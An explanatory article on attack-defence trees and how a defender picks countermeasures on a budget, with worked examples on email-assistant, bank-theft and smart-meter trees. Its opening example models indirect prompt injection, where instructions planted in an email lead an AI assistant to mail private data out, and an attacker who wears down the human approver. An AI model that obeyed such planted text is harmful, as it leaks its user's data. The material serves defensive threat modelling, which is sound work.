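# Attack-defence trees and choosing security countermeasures for AI systems on a limited budget

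## What an attack-defence tree is and what choosing on a budget means

An attack-defence tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal and the countermeasures that could block them. The goal is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it, the analyst writes the sub-goals that would achieve it and breaks those down until only single actions, called attack steps, remain. The analyst then attaches countermeasures to the nodes they block. *Beyond 2014*, a survey of the field by Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), describes how security engineers have drawn these trees, or the simpler attack trees they developed from, for voting schemes, electricity networks, cash-machine fraud and the tracking of radio-tagged goods. Once the analyst has added costs for both attacker and defender, the tree can also help a defender with limited money decide which countermeasures to buy.

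Defenders of AI systems face that decision with some unfamiliar things to protect. One is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Another is control over what a language model does. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, so an attacker can try to pass off text in a document as instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

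### A small tree

Take an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a person's email and can send replies. The attacker wants private data from the mailbox to reach an outsider. One way is to plant instructions in an email and have the assistant use its permission to send. The other is to steal the account and read the mail directly. The owner can respond by having a person approve every outgoing message. As an outline, the tree looks like this:

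- Private data reaches an outsider (OR)
  - The assistant mails the data out (AND)
    - *p*: plant instructions in an email that the assistant reads
    - *s*: make the assistant use its permission to send; blocked by *h*, human approval
  - *t*: steal the owner's account

The root is an OR node, so the attack succeeds if either branch does. The first branch is an AND node, so it succeeds only if the attacker plants instructions and the assistant is able to send. A third type of gate connects the sending step to its countermeasure, approval. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, call it an inhibition gate and give it exactly two inputs, one from the attack and one from the defence. The gate passes the attack step through unless the countermeasure is active.

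The AND node doesn't show the order of the steps. The planted email has to be in the mailbox before the assistant can act on it, and an ordered-AND gate (many papers write SAND, for sequential AND) shows this order. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, the article that popularised the method, used plain AND nodes even where the order was obvious. Wideł and colleagues point to one of his trees, in which the attacker must get access to a hard drive and read a file from it.

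### Which attacks reach the root

Write 1 for an action that someone takes and 0 for one that nobody takes. The structure function is the true/false rule that turns the two sides' choices into a verdict on the root: 1 if the attacker gets there, 0 if not. Copae and colleagues define it node by node. A leaf has whatever value its owner gave it. An AND node is 1 when all its children are 1, an OR node when at least one child is. An inhibition gate is 1 when the attack step is 1 and the countermeasure is 0. For the email tree this comes to

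$$f = (p \wedge s \wedge \neg h) \vee t$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not".

A portfolio is the set of countermeasures a defender buys together. If the portfolio is empty, $h = 0$. An attacker who plants instructions and triggers the sending step but leaves the account alone then gives $f = (1 \wedge 1 \wedge 1) \vee 0 = 1$, and the data leaks. If the portfolio contains human approval, $h = 1$, and the same attack gives $f = (1 \wedge 1 \wedge 0) \vee 0 = 0$, so the data does not leak.

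The attacker may choose a different attack, though. With $t = 1$, the function returns 1 whatever the value of $h$. The three attack steps allow eight combinations, of which five reach the root when the defender buys nothing and four when the defender buys approval. This drop is hard to interpret because the attacker needs only one combination that works. The defender's security depends on how difficult the remaining four are to carry out.

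The true/false rule also doesn't account for order. It gives the same answer for an AND node and an ordered-AND node with the same children, so Wideł and colleagues survey richer interpretations for trees that use both.

### Putting costs on the steps

An attribute is a value attached to a step or a countermeasure, such as its cost, the time it takes, the skill it requires or its probability of success. Suppose planting the instructions costs the attacker 2, triggering the sending step 3 and stealing the account 20 (invented figures, in thousands of dollars). To move costs up a tree, Schneier gives an AND node the sum of its children's costs and an OR node the cost of its cheapest child. The assistant branch therefore costs 2 + 3 = 5, and the root costs 5, the smaller of 5 and 20.

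A blocked step has infinite cost. With human approval in place, the assistant branch has infinite cost and the root costs 20. Approval therefore raises the attacker's cost by 15. A stricter approver can't raise it further, because the attacker will use the account instead.

Schneier shows the same effect with a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Adding $60,000 to the cost of one leaf therefore adds only $40,000 at the root.

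Other attributes follow other rules. Copae and colleagues tabulate five:

| Attribute | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | smallest | sum |
| Minimum time, steps one after another | smallest | sum |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | smallest | largest |
| Minimum skill | smallest | largest |
| Probability of success | largest | product |

Using an ordered-AND gate changes the two rows for time but not the cost. If the planted email takes four hours to have its effect and the sending takes one, a plain AND node, read as parallel work, gives four hours, while the ordered version gives five because the steps happen one after the other.

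Multiplying probabilities, as in the last row, assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) lists this among the extra assumptions that probability calculations require. The assumption looks doubtful in the email tree, because an assistant that has already accepted the planted instructions is probably much more likely to send the data than an average assistant.

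Adding up costs can also mislead, because an action listed twice is counted twice. *Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the attacker needs two actions, costing 5 and 7, and must also overcome a countermeasure, for 6, making a total of 18. If the analyst writes the first action down twice, the new tree is still equivalent to the old one under the true/false rule, but the sum rises to 23. This duplication arises naturally when one step serves several branches of a large tree, such as a stolen password that opens more than one system.

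### Comparing portfolios

A single countermeasure gives the defender little to choose between, so we add a second, a hardware login key that blocks account theft. The key costs the defender 6 and human approval costs 8. Here are three options.

1. Buy nothing. The defender spends 0 and the cheapest attack costs 5.
2. Buy the login key. The defender spends 6 and the cheapest attack still costs 5.
3. Buy human approval. The defender spends 8 and the cheapest attack costs 20.

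One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. The defender wants to spend little and make the attack expensive. Option 1 dominates option 2 because it gives the same protection for less money. Neither option 1 nor option 3 dominates the other, because option 1 is cheaper and option 3 protects better. No calculation can determine which of the two a defender should prefer. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front.

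The fourth option is to buy both for 14. This blocks every attack path in the tree, so the attacker's cost becomes infinite and the option joins the front. The login key is therefore very valuable, but only when combined with human approval. A defender who scored countermeasures one at a time and bought from the top of the list would miss this, which is the main reason to compare whole portfolios.

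The infinite cost means only that no path the analyst included in the tree is still open, and Schneier warns that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

The budget problem now fits in one line: choose the portfolio that leaves the attacker worst off without exceeding budget $B$. In symbols, with $c$ for cost, $P$ for a portfolio and $A$ for an attack,

$$\max_{P:\,c(P)\le B}\ \ \min_{A:\,f(P,A)=1} c(A)$$

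The inner part finds the cost of the cheapest attack that reaches the root against a given portfolio, or infinity if no attack does. The outer part picks the affordable portfolio that makes this cost highest. In the email tree, the best choice is to buy nothing with a budget of 7, human approval with a budget of 10, and both countermeasures with a budget of 14.

In this formula, the attacker moves second. Copae and colleagues use the same order in their model. The defender commits first, then the attacker sees the defences and picks the cheapest attack that still works. Real attackers often know less about the defences, so this assumption is cautious.

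Checking every portfolio by hand quickly becomes impractical because each extra countermeasure doubles the number of portfolios, so 20 countermeasures give more than a million. Some algorithms compute the whole Pareto front, and integer programming (optimisation over whole-number choices, here whether to buy each countermeasure) can find the best portfolio for one fixed budget.

Suppose next that the attacker could wear the approver down with dozens of plausible messages a day until they approve whatever appears, at a cost of 4. This attack step blocks the human approval countermeasure through a second inhibition gate, so the assistant branch now costs 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 instead of being infinite. Human approval therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack from 5 to 9, instead of to 20. Adding the login key doesn't raise it further, because the attacker can still go through the assistant without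 using the account. A defender with a budget of 14 should now buy only human approval, for 8, and leave out the login key.

### Countermeasures with nothing in common

This arithmetic works even when the countermeasures are of very different kinds. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictitious data-hosting company whose tree includes employee screening, strong passwords, locks, reinforced windows, security guards and video cameras.

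An AI company faces a similarly mixed list of threats. A bribed engineer could steal model weights, or an attacker could take them through a flaw in server software. Mailbox data could leak through a planted email or an employee who sells a login. Staff vetting works against the bribed engineer and the employee, while an input filter, software that screens text before it reaches the model, works against the planted email. The same budget pays for both, but vetting is measured in employees cleared and filtering in the share of malicious texts caught. With the tree, the company can compare them by how much each raises the cost of the cheapest attack on the root.

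Without such a comparison, defenders tend to spend on the part of the system they already argue about. Schneier's example is PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. His tree of ways to read a PGP message includes attacks much easier than breaking the key, such as recording what the victim types, and a longer key makes none of them harder.

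An input filter fits the inhibition gate badly, because the gate is either open or shut, while a filter catches some malicious texts and misses others. The analyst can instead treat the filter as making a step more expensive but still possible, as Schneier does with higher pay for employees, or can lower the step's probability of success. Both options require a numerical estimate. Schneier expects "painstaking research" behind the value on each leaf, and adds that the values change as attacks become easier.

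### Where the method came from

Safety engineers were using fault trees to trace the causes of failures in the 1960s. According to a 2013 survey by Kordy and colleagues, Weiss published a security version, the threat logic tree, in 1991, and the name "attack tree" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. The survey counts more than 30 related formalisms. Schneier's article on attack trees appeared in 1999, but a patent application he filed in December 1996 already names allocating a security budget as one of their uses.

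The trees in the 1999 article have no nodes for countermeasures, so the analyst works out a countermeasure's effect by changing a leaf's value and recalculating. *Defense trees for economic evaluation of security investments* (Bistarelli, 2006) adds countermeasures to the tree, but only at the leaves. It then uses the tree to calculate the defender's return on security investment and the attacker's return on the attack.

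Attack-defence trees removed that restriction. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues presented a preliminary version in 2010 and the full one in 2014. The analyst can attach a countermeasure to any node and break it down into parts, and the attacker can counter it in turn, as with the worn-down approver. The trees in *Attack countermeasure trees (ACT)* (Roy, Kim and Trivedi, 2012) also allow countermeasures at any node, and they separate detecting an attack from mitigating it. However, they leave out the attacker's responses to countermeasures, which seems a real loss for AI systems.

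The 2014 cost example leaves out what the defender paid. It gives the defender's action a value of infinity because the attacker cannot perform it. Copae and colleagues say that research on attack-defence trees had priced only the attacker's actions, and they give each side its own attributes. Their claim is fair for attack-defence trees in the strict sense, but related formalisms, including Bistarelli's, counted the defender's money well before 2025. In *Scalable optimal countermeasure selection using implicit enumeration on attack countermeasure trees*, Roy, Kim and Trivedi (2012) start from the problem that a defender with limited funds cannot install every countermeasure. They also object that existing methods could not find the best set of countermeasures unless someone had first assigned probabilities to the tree.

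## A bank-theft tree: what each extra unit of defence spending buys

The email tree had two countermeasures and therefore four portfolios, few enough to evaluate by hand. For larger trees, Copae and colleagues give two algorithms that compute the whole Pareto front, and they test both on a tree about stealing money from a bank account. The two results differ on what the defender should buy first because a single attack step, phishing, appears in the tree twice.

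Both algorithms represent a portfolio as a pair of numbers, the defender's spending followed by the cost of the cheapest remaining attack. Human approval in the email tree, for example, was (8, 20). The front, sorted by the defender's spending, shows what the cheapest remaining attack costs at each level of spending.

### Two branches, worked from the leaves up

The bottom-up algorithm computes a small Pareto front for every node, starting at the leaves and combining the children's fronts into their parent's until it reaches the root. Copae and colleagues demonstrate it on a tree with an OR root and two branches. In one branch, the attack step costs 5 and its countermeasure costs 4. In the other, the attack step costs 10 and its countermeasure costs 8.

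1. *Leaves.* The defender has no choice to make at an attack step, so each has one pair: (0, 5) and (0, 10). A countermeasure has two pairs, because the defender can leave it or buy it. They are (0, 0) and (4, ∞) in the cheap branch, and (0, 0) and (8, ∞) in the dear one. The second number here is what the attacker pays to get past the countermeasure. That is nothing if the defender didn't buy it and infinity if the defender did, since no attack step in this tree defeats it.
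2. *Inhibition gates.* The attacker has to perform the attack step and also get past the countermeasure, so the attacker's numbers add. The defender's numbers add too. The cheap branch becomes (0, 5) and (4, ∞), the dear one (0, 10) and (8, ∞).
3. *The root.* The algorithm pairs every entry from one branch with every entry from the other, which makes four combinations. The defender's spending adds, while the attacker needs only one branch and takes the cheaper. This gives (0, 5), (8, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞).
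4. *Discarding.* Spending 8 to leave the attack at 5 is worse than spending nothing to leave it at 5, so (8, 5) goes.

The front is (0, 5), (4, 10), (12, ∞). The first 4 units of defence spending double the attacker's cost from 5 to 10. The next 7 add nothing, and the twelfth makes a successful attack impossible. Like the login key in the email tree, the countermeasure that costs 8 has no effect until the defender has also bought the one that costs 4.

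The algorithm is fast because it discards dominated pairs at every node. It can do this because a pair that is dominated inside its own branch can't become useful higher up the tree.

Countermeasures can have AND and OR gates too, but the rules for the attacker's cost are reversed. If a countermeasure needs both of its parts to work, the attacker has to break only one and pays for the cheaper one. If either part is enough, the attacker has to break both and pays the sum. At every gate, the defender's cost is the sum of the parts' costs.

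For other attributes, the analyst replaces adding and taking the minimum with the operations tabulated earlier. The values for a blocked step and a free one also change. They are infinity and 0 for cost, and should be 0 and 1 for probability of success. Copae and colleagues print the two probability values the other way round, which must be a slip, since a blocked step cannot succeed.

### The bank tree with two phishing attacks

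In *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, Kordy and Wideł (2018) adapted the tree from a sample that came with a tree-drawing program and assigned a cost to each attack step. Copae and colleagues added costs for the three countermeasures. None of these figures has a unit or is based on measurement, so the case can be used to test the method but not to advise a bank.

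- Steal money from the account (OR)
  - Through a cash machine (AND)
    - Learn the PIN (OR)
      - watch the customer type it, 20; blocked by covering the keypad (price 30), which a hidden camera defeats for 75
      - force the customer to reveal it, 100
    - Steal the card, 60
    - Withdraw the cash, 10
  - Through online banking (AND)
    - Get the password (OR)
      - phishing, 70
      - guess it, 120; blocked by a strong password (price 10)
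    - Get the user name (OR)
      - phishing, 70
      - guess it, 120
    - Log in and make a transfer, 10; blocked by SMS authentication (price 20), which stealing the phone defeats for 60

The bottom-up algorithm works only on trees in which every node has one parent. Phishing has two, so Copae and colleagues temporarily assume that the attacker must phish twice, once for the password and once for the user name.

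On that assumption, the cash-machine branch costs 20 + 60 + 10 = 90. If the customer covers the keypad, the thief also needs the camera, which raises the cost of learning the PIN to 95. That is still slightly cheaper than force, so the branch costs 165. The online branch costs 70 + 70 + 10 = 150, or 210 if SMS authentication means the thief must steal the phone too.

At the root the thief takes the cheaper branch, and the front is (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165). The defender should begin with the keypad, which costs 30 units and raises the cost of theft by 60. The online branch is then the cheaper one, and spending another 20 units on SMS authentication raises the cost of theft by 15 more. SMS authentication alone is not on the front, because without the keypad the thief wouldn't use the online branch anyway.

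Kordy and Wideł had also calculated 165, but as a single number for the whole tree. They gave every countermeasure an infinite value, which amounts to assuming that the defender has bought all of them. Their result is the last point on the front, so a defender with 30 units to spend can't use it to decide which countermeasures to buy.

### The bank tree with one phishing attack

A repeated label in a tree can stand for separate actions, such as a burglar going through the same door on the way in and on the way out, or for one action with several consequences, such as cutting the power to a building. Kordy and Wideł treat phishing as the second kind, because a single fake website and a single email can collect both the user name and the password. The thief therefore pays the 70 for phishing only once.

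The online branch then costs 80 instead of 150, or 140 instead of 210 with SMS authentication. The table compares the two ways of counting and leaves out strong passwords, which change none of the figures.

| Portfolio and price | Cash-machine branch | Online branch, phishing twice | Online branch, phishing once | Cheapest theft, phishing twice | Cheapest theft, phishing once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
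| Nothing, 0 | 90 | 150 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| SMS authentication, 20 | 90 | 210 | 140 | 90 | 90 |
| Covered keypad, 30 | 165 | 150 | 80 | 150 | 80 |
| Both, 50 | 165 | 210 | 140 | 165 | 140 |

Counting phishing once gives the front (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140), which Copae and colleagues also compute with their other algorithm. The covered keypad alone is no longer on the front, although it had looked like the obvious first purchase.

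A defender with 30 units who trusts the double count buys the keypad and expects the cheapest theft to cost 150. It still costs 80, because the thief can phish once, log in and make the transfer. SMS authentication would have cost 20 and raised the figure to 90. A defender with 50 units buys both countermeasures under either count, so the double count only overstates the result by 25. The miscount therefore matters most to defenders who can't afford every countermeasure, who are the ones the front is meant to help.

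Counting phishing once instead of twice also changes which purchase brings the larger return. The second purchase adds little when phishing is counted twice, but when it is counted once, the first 20 units of spending bring an increase of 10 and the next 30 bring an increase of 50. A defender who stopped after buying SMS authentication because it had achieved so little would miss that larger increase.

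This is awkward for any method that adds up separate scores for each countermeasure. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the mitigations that appear on the most important attack paths and chooses among them as a 0–1 knapsack problem, which means finding the set with the highest total value that fits the budget. In a standard knapsack problem, each item has a fixed value. In the bank tree, however, a covered keypad is worth 0 alone, SMS authentication is worth 10 alone, and the two together are worth 60. If the separate scores were used, the keypad would never be selected, whatever the budget. The analyst could list the pair as a single item, but knowing which pairs to list requires working out how the branches compete, which is already most of the work.

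### The countermeasure that never appears

Strong passwords are the cheapest item in the tree, but they don't appear on the double-count front. Copae and colleagues take this to suggest that strong passwords don't help the defender and should be avoided. They are missing from the single-count front too. A strong password only stops guessing, which costs the thief 120, and the thief can phish for 70 instead.

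Making phishing impossible wouldn't change this. Guessing both the user name and the password and then logging in costs 250. No countermeasure in the tree touches the thief who forces the customer to reveal the PIN, steals the card and withdraws the cash, and that path costs 170. It puts a ceiling on what any budget can achieve, and guessing lies above the ceiling. (An attack path missing from the tree could only lower the true figures further.)

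The advice to avoid strong passwords is fragile, though, because it follows from two invented costs of 120. Kordy and Wideł point out that guessing becomes a different kind of attack when the thief has enough computing power, and that the tree has no good way to represent this. Suppose the thief already knows the user name, as is likely when it is an email address, and a program can guess a weak password for 30. The cheapest theft then costs 40. A strong password costs the defender 10 and raises the cost of the cheapest theft to 80, which makes it the best bargain in the tree and the first defence to buy.

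### Why shared steps defeat the bottom-up method

When the algorithm reaches the AND node for online banking, it has a value of 70 from each of the password and user-name nodes. It has no record that both values came from the same email, so it adds them as it would for any two steps.

Subtracting duplicates afterwards doesn't solve the problem in general. Kordy and Wideł give a small example with three attack steps, *x*, *y* and *z*, which cost 3, 4 and 1. The attacker has to achieve two sub-goals, the first through *x* or *y* and the second through *x* or *z*. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm picks the cheaper step for each sub-goal, which is *x* for the first and *z* for the second, at a total cost of 4. But *x* alone achieves both sub-goals and costs 3. The algorithm's answer contains no duplicate to subtract. The error arises because the algorithm compares *z* with the full cost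 of *x* for the second sub-goal, even though it has already chosen *x* for the first and using it again would add no cost.

Counting a repeated step twice doesn't distort some attributes. The skill that an AND node requires is the highest among its children, so counting a step that requires a skill of 70 twice still gives 70. Kordy and Wideł prove that the bottom-up result is right if the tree has no repeated steps, or if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Cost and probability of success don't meet the second condition. For example, a phishing attack that works half the time would be given a one-in-four chance of success if the analyst counted it twice. Both errors make the system look safer than it is, because they overstate the attack's cost or understate its chance of success.

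Repeating a countermeasure in the tree has the opposite effect on the calculated cost. Some countermeasures block nodes in several branches, as staff vetting does at the AI company described earlier. If the analyst gave each branch its own copy of such a countermeasure, the defender would be charged for it once per branch. It would look overpriced and might drop off the front for that reason alone.

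For a tree with only a few shared steps, Kordy and Wideł offer a simple fix that keeps the bottom-up method. The analyst runs the calculation twice, once assuming the thief doesn't phish and once assuming he does. In the first case, phishing is given an infinite cost, and the cheapest theft with every countermeasure in place costs 165. In the second, phishing is given a cost of zero, the calculation gives 70, and the analyst adds the true cost of phishing, also 70, once at the end, for a total of 140. The answer is the smaller total, 140. Each further shared step doubles the number of calculations, so a tree with ten of them may need about a thousand.

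### Decision diagrams with the defences first

Copae and colleagues compute the whole front differently, using a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart version of the structure function. Each node stands for one countermeasure or attack step and has two exits, "not done" (0) and "done" (1). Every route ends at 1 if the attacker reaches the root of the tree, or at 0 if not. The diagram merges identical parts and skips any step that doesn't affect the outcome.

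A route through the diagram includes each step at most once, so the attacker never pays for phishing twice, even though it may serve five branches of the original tree.

The order of the nodes also matters. Copae and colleagues require every countermeasure to come before every attack step, which they call a defence-first ordering. Each path down through the countermeasures therefore fixes a portfolio, and the part of the diagram below it covers the attacker's best reply to that portfolio. The calculation runs from bottom to top, with one rule for attack steps and another for countermeasures.

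At an attack step, the attacker either skips the step and pays whatever the "not done" exit costs, or performs it and pays its price plus whatever the "done" exit costs. The smaller figure stands. In symbols, for a step $a$ with price $c(a)$,

$$\text{cost} = \min\big(\text{cost}_{0},\; c(a) + \text{cost}_{1}\big)$$

where $\text{cost}_0$ and $\text{cost}_1$ are the costs at the two exits. For the bank tree with no countermeasures, take the phishing node and suppose it comes before the other attack steps. A thief who skips phishing is left with the cash machine, at 90. A thief who phishes pays 70 and needs only 10 more to log in and make the transfer. The smaller figure is 80.

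At a countermeasure, the algorithm adds the countermeasure's price to each pair in the front from the "done" exit, combines the result with the front from the "not done" exit, and discards any dominated pairs. Suppose the bank diagram has the keypad first and SMS authentication second, with strong passwords left out. Without the keypad, the SMS node has the pairs (0, 80) and (20, 90). With the keypad, it has (0, 80) and (20, 140), which become (30, 80) and (50, 140) after adding the keypad's price of 30. When the two fronts are combined, (30, 80) is discarded because (0, 80) gives the same protection at no cost. The correct front is therefore (0, 80), (20, 90) and (50, 140).

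This would not work if the attack steps came first. The thief would have to decide whether to phish before the diagram had fixed whether SMS authentication was in place, and the single minimum in the formula would not correspond to a single portfolio. Putting the defences first makes the diagram follow the order of play, in which the defender chooses before the thief.

### How long the computation takes

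No algorithm can be fast on every tree, because the Pareto front can grow exponentially with the number of countermeasures. Copae and colleagues construct a tree with *n* countermeasures that cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each countermeasure there is an attack step of the same cost that disables it, and the attacker has to disable everything the defender has bought. With three countermeasures, the defender can spend any whole amount from 0 to 7, and the attacker must spend the same amount. This gives eight pairs, from (0, 0) and (1, 1) up to (7, 7). None dominates another, since more protection always costs more, so all eight are on the front. With *n* countermeasures the front has $2^n$ points, one for every portfolio, so any algorithm that lists them all needs at least $2^n$ steps.

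Shared steps also make the computation hard, even when the answer is a single number. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022), which uses decision diagrams for trees without countermeasures, proves that computing such a number with shared steps is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Its algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the diagram, but the diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the nodes, and finding the best order is also NP-hard. The defence-first rule further limits which orders can be used.

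Typical trees take much less time to analyse than the worst case. Copae and colleagues generated random trees and timed their methods on an ordinary desktop computer. Their baseline was a naive method that tries every attack against every portfolio. For the bank tree, with three countermeasures and ten distinct attack steps, that would mean 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 combinations. On some random trees with fewer than 50 nodes, the naive method already came close to their limit of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. On certain small trees it was faster than the decision diagrams, probably because building a diagram for a small tree takes more time than it saves.

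The bottom-up method and the diagrams could handle much larger trees. On trees of 300 to 325 nodes without shared steps, where both methods give the right answer, the bottom-up method took roughly a thousandth of a second and the diagrams roughly a thousand seconds. In the thesis behind the paper, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, Copae (2024) also tried integer programming and concluded that no one technique is best for every kind of tree. The bottom-up method was fastest where it applies, and the diagrams were most efficient for trees with shared steps.

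Even a factor of a million in speed is a poor reason to treat a shared step as two, because a thousand seconds is only about 17 minutes and few organisations set a security budget more than a few times a year. The timings also deserve some caution, because Copae and colleagues had to use random trees in place of large real ones. They found few published trees with more than 50 nodes and attributed the scarcity of trees above 100 to confidentiality. A real organisation's tree may have more shared steps than a random one, since the same stolen password or bribed employee tends to appear in many places, and it isn't clear how that would affect the size of the diagram.

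### Choosing a point and trusting it

To choose among the three portfolios on the correct front, the defender needs to estimate the thief's gain. Suppose that a thief attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost of the attack, with both measured in the same currency. If the gain is 85, SMS authentication deters the thief by raising that cost from 80 to 90. If the gain is 120, SMS authentication alone is wasted money, and the defender needs both countermeasures. If the gain is 150, nothing in the tree will deter the thief. SMS authentication alone, the middle point of the front at (20, 90), is therefore Pareto-optimal but worth buying only against thieves whose gain is between 80 and 90.

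*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) directly addresses when to stop spending. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds, as here. The defender can invest in discovery and in repair. For each, the model calculates how much a little more investment would reduce the expected loss, taking the attacker's response into account, and compares that reduction with the price of the extra investment. If neither reduction exceeds its price, the defender does best to stay at the baseline. A Pareto front doesn't include the defender's loss, so it can rule out bad purchases but can't show whether a good one is worth the money.

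Copae and colleagues acknowledge that their case study leaves out uncertainty in the figures, changes in the system over time, and organisational constraints. To see how much uncertainty can matter, suppose phishing costs 85 instead of 70, a difference well within the error of such an estimate. The online branch now costs 95, slightly more than the cash machine, and the front becomes (0, 90), (30, 95), (50, 155). Raising one figure by about a fifth has changed the best first purchase from SMS authentication to the covered keypad, even with phishing counted correctly. Buying both countermeasures for 50 stays on the front in either case, so it is the safer recommendation.

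To handle part of this, Copae and colleagues suggest adding attacks and defences that fail with some probability, and point to Aslanyan and Nielson's *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees*, which optimises cost and probability together. That would help with a phishing email that works only some of the time, but not if the analyst doesn't know whether it works a tenth or half of the time.

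The treatment of time is a limit of a different sort. In the bank tree, the thief picks a whole path at the start, pays for it and succeeds. A real thief tries something, sees whether it works and thinks again. Fedorov (2025), in *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata*, converts the trees into games between two players because he finds that the usual models can express too little. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) lets the attacker choose again at every stage, according to which controls are within reach and how many failures have occurred at each. The defender spreads a fixed total of protection over the controls, and the attacker maximises

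$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the time at which the attack succeeds, infinite if it never does, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly a delayed success loses its value. A control that only slows the attacker down therefore still counts for something.

The costs in the bank tree change noticeably if the thief already has the customer's card. The thief no longer has to pay 60 for it, so the cash-machine branch costs only 30 more: 20 to watch the PIN and 10 to withdraw the money. SMS authentication does nothing against this thief. Covering the keypad, which added no protection on the correct front, now raises the cost of the cheapest remaining theft from 30 to 80.

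## An electricity-meter tree: choosing countermeasures with a fixed budget

The bank tree had three countermeasures with invented prices. Fila and Wideł's *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters* covers a larger case with a fixed budget. (Fila previously published as Kordy, so both also worked on the bank tree.) The attacker is a fifth-year engineering student who wants the electricity meter in his rented flat to record less than he uses. The defender is a small local electricity provider with a budget of 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 euros.

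### The tree and its estimates

Fila and Wideł started from an attack tree that the US Department of Energy had analysed, then added more attacks and the countermeasures. Their tree has 68 nodes, with five shared attack steps and three countermeasures that appear in more than one place. It contains 33 attacks, which follow three approaches.

- The student does it himself. He downloads hacking software, buys or makes an optical probe (a device that connects to the meter's light port), connects it and changes the settings.
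- A technician does it for him. The student learns about the provider's staff from the internet, from its rubbish or by working there as an intern, then bribes or coerces a suitable technician.
- The student gets a job as a field technician and uses the official tools.

The provider can choose from eight countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Price in euros | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting new employees | 320 | getting hired, as an intern or a technician |
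| Warning staff about common tricks | 1,500 | tricking a technician into revealing a password |
| Limiting staff information online | 9,600 | researching staff on the internet |
| Limiting leaks of documents and objects | 9,600 | searching the rubbish |
| Strong passwords | 11,600 | guessing the meter's password |
| Limit on failed logins | 11,600 | guessing the meter's password |
| Password for connecting to the meter | 13,600 | connecting the probe, unless the student obtains the password |
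| Authentication for changing the settings | 13,600 | changing the settings with unauthorised software |

Seven people with roughly the student's expertise estimated six attributes for every attack step: cost, time, probability of success, and the cybersecurity, technical and social skill it requires. This took each of them about an hour. Fila and Wideł kept any value that at least six of the seven agreed on. They averaged the probabilities and settled the other disagreements in three hours of discussion, leaving the hardest cases to the participant who knew the meters best.

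Estimators who resemble the attacker can help predict which attack he will try, because he acts on his own beliefs. They are less helpful for predicting whether the attack will work. Fila and Wideł also report advice from industry practitioners that discussion gives better numbers than averaging, since an average can include answers from people who misunderstood the question. Probability, the attribute they averaged, is the one they found hardest to estimate. They explain what the provider's prices cover, such as security consultants and meetings, but not how they arrived at the figures.

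### Why the attacker's cost is not enough

One attack costs the student nothing. He searches the provider's rubbish for information about its staff, picks a technician and coerces him into changing the meter. But this could take months, has an estimated 6% chance of success and requires him to force someone to break the law. Buying a probe for 71.20 euros and doing the work himself takes less than a week and has a 64% chance of success. A defender who looked only at cost would prepare for the first attack and overlook the second.

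One remedy, combining all the attributes into a single score, requires deciding how many euros a level of technical skill is worth, which is hard. Fila and Wideł, in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, keep the attributes separate instead. Each step has a list of attribute values, and each node of the tree has a set of such lists. The method works from the leaves up, combining these sets by each attribute's own rule and discarding dominated lists, as the bottom-up algorithm did with pairs of costs.

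The student can make a probe or buy one. Making one costs 14 euros, works 41% of the time and needs advanced technical skill. Buying one costs 71.20 euros, always works and needs only basic skill. Neither option dominates the other, so both stay in the analysis. The student must also find the software, connect the probe and change the settings, which succeed with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.75. The attack with the home-made probe therefore costs 14 euros and succeeds with a probability of 0.41 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.26, while the attack with the bought probe costs 71.20 euros and succeeds with a probability of 0.64. Both attacks require the same skills, because changing the settings needs advanced technical skill. Both are on the Pareto front, and the student has to decide whether the higher probability of success is worth an extra 57 euros.

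The method also works with shared steps, as long as adding a step can never make an attack better on any attribute. Fila and Wideł prove that a combination of attributes has this property if each attribute has it separately. The repeated calculation described for the bank tree, which first rules out each shared step and then makes it free, therefore still gives the right answer. However, fronts grow quickly as attributes are added. On one random tree with 47 nodes, the front had 4 points with three attributes and 378 with seven.

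Leaving out an attribute can also mislead. In the same paper, Fila and Wideł compare several sets of countermeasures on the meter tree using cost, time and the three skills, but not probability. Vetting employees for 320 euros removes one of the four points on the attacker's front. Adding a connection password and a limit on failed logins for another 25,200 euros removes no more points, so the password looks worthless. This comparison misses the password's effect on a student who buys a probe. Without probability, the bought probe isn't on the front, because the home-made one is cheaper and otherwise equal. With a connection password in place, the student would also have to obtain the password. Guessing it works 65% of the time and entering it works 99% of the time, so his chance of success would fall from 64% to about 41%.

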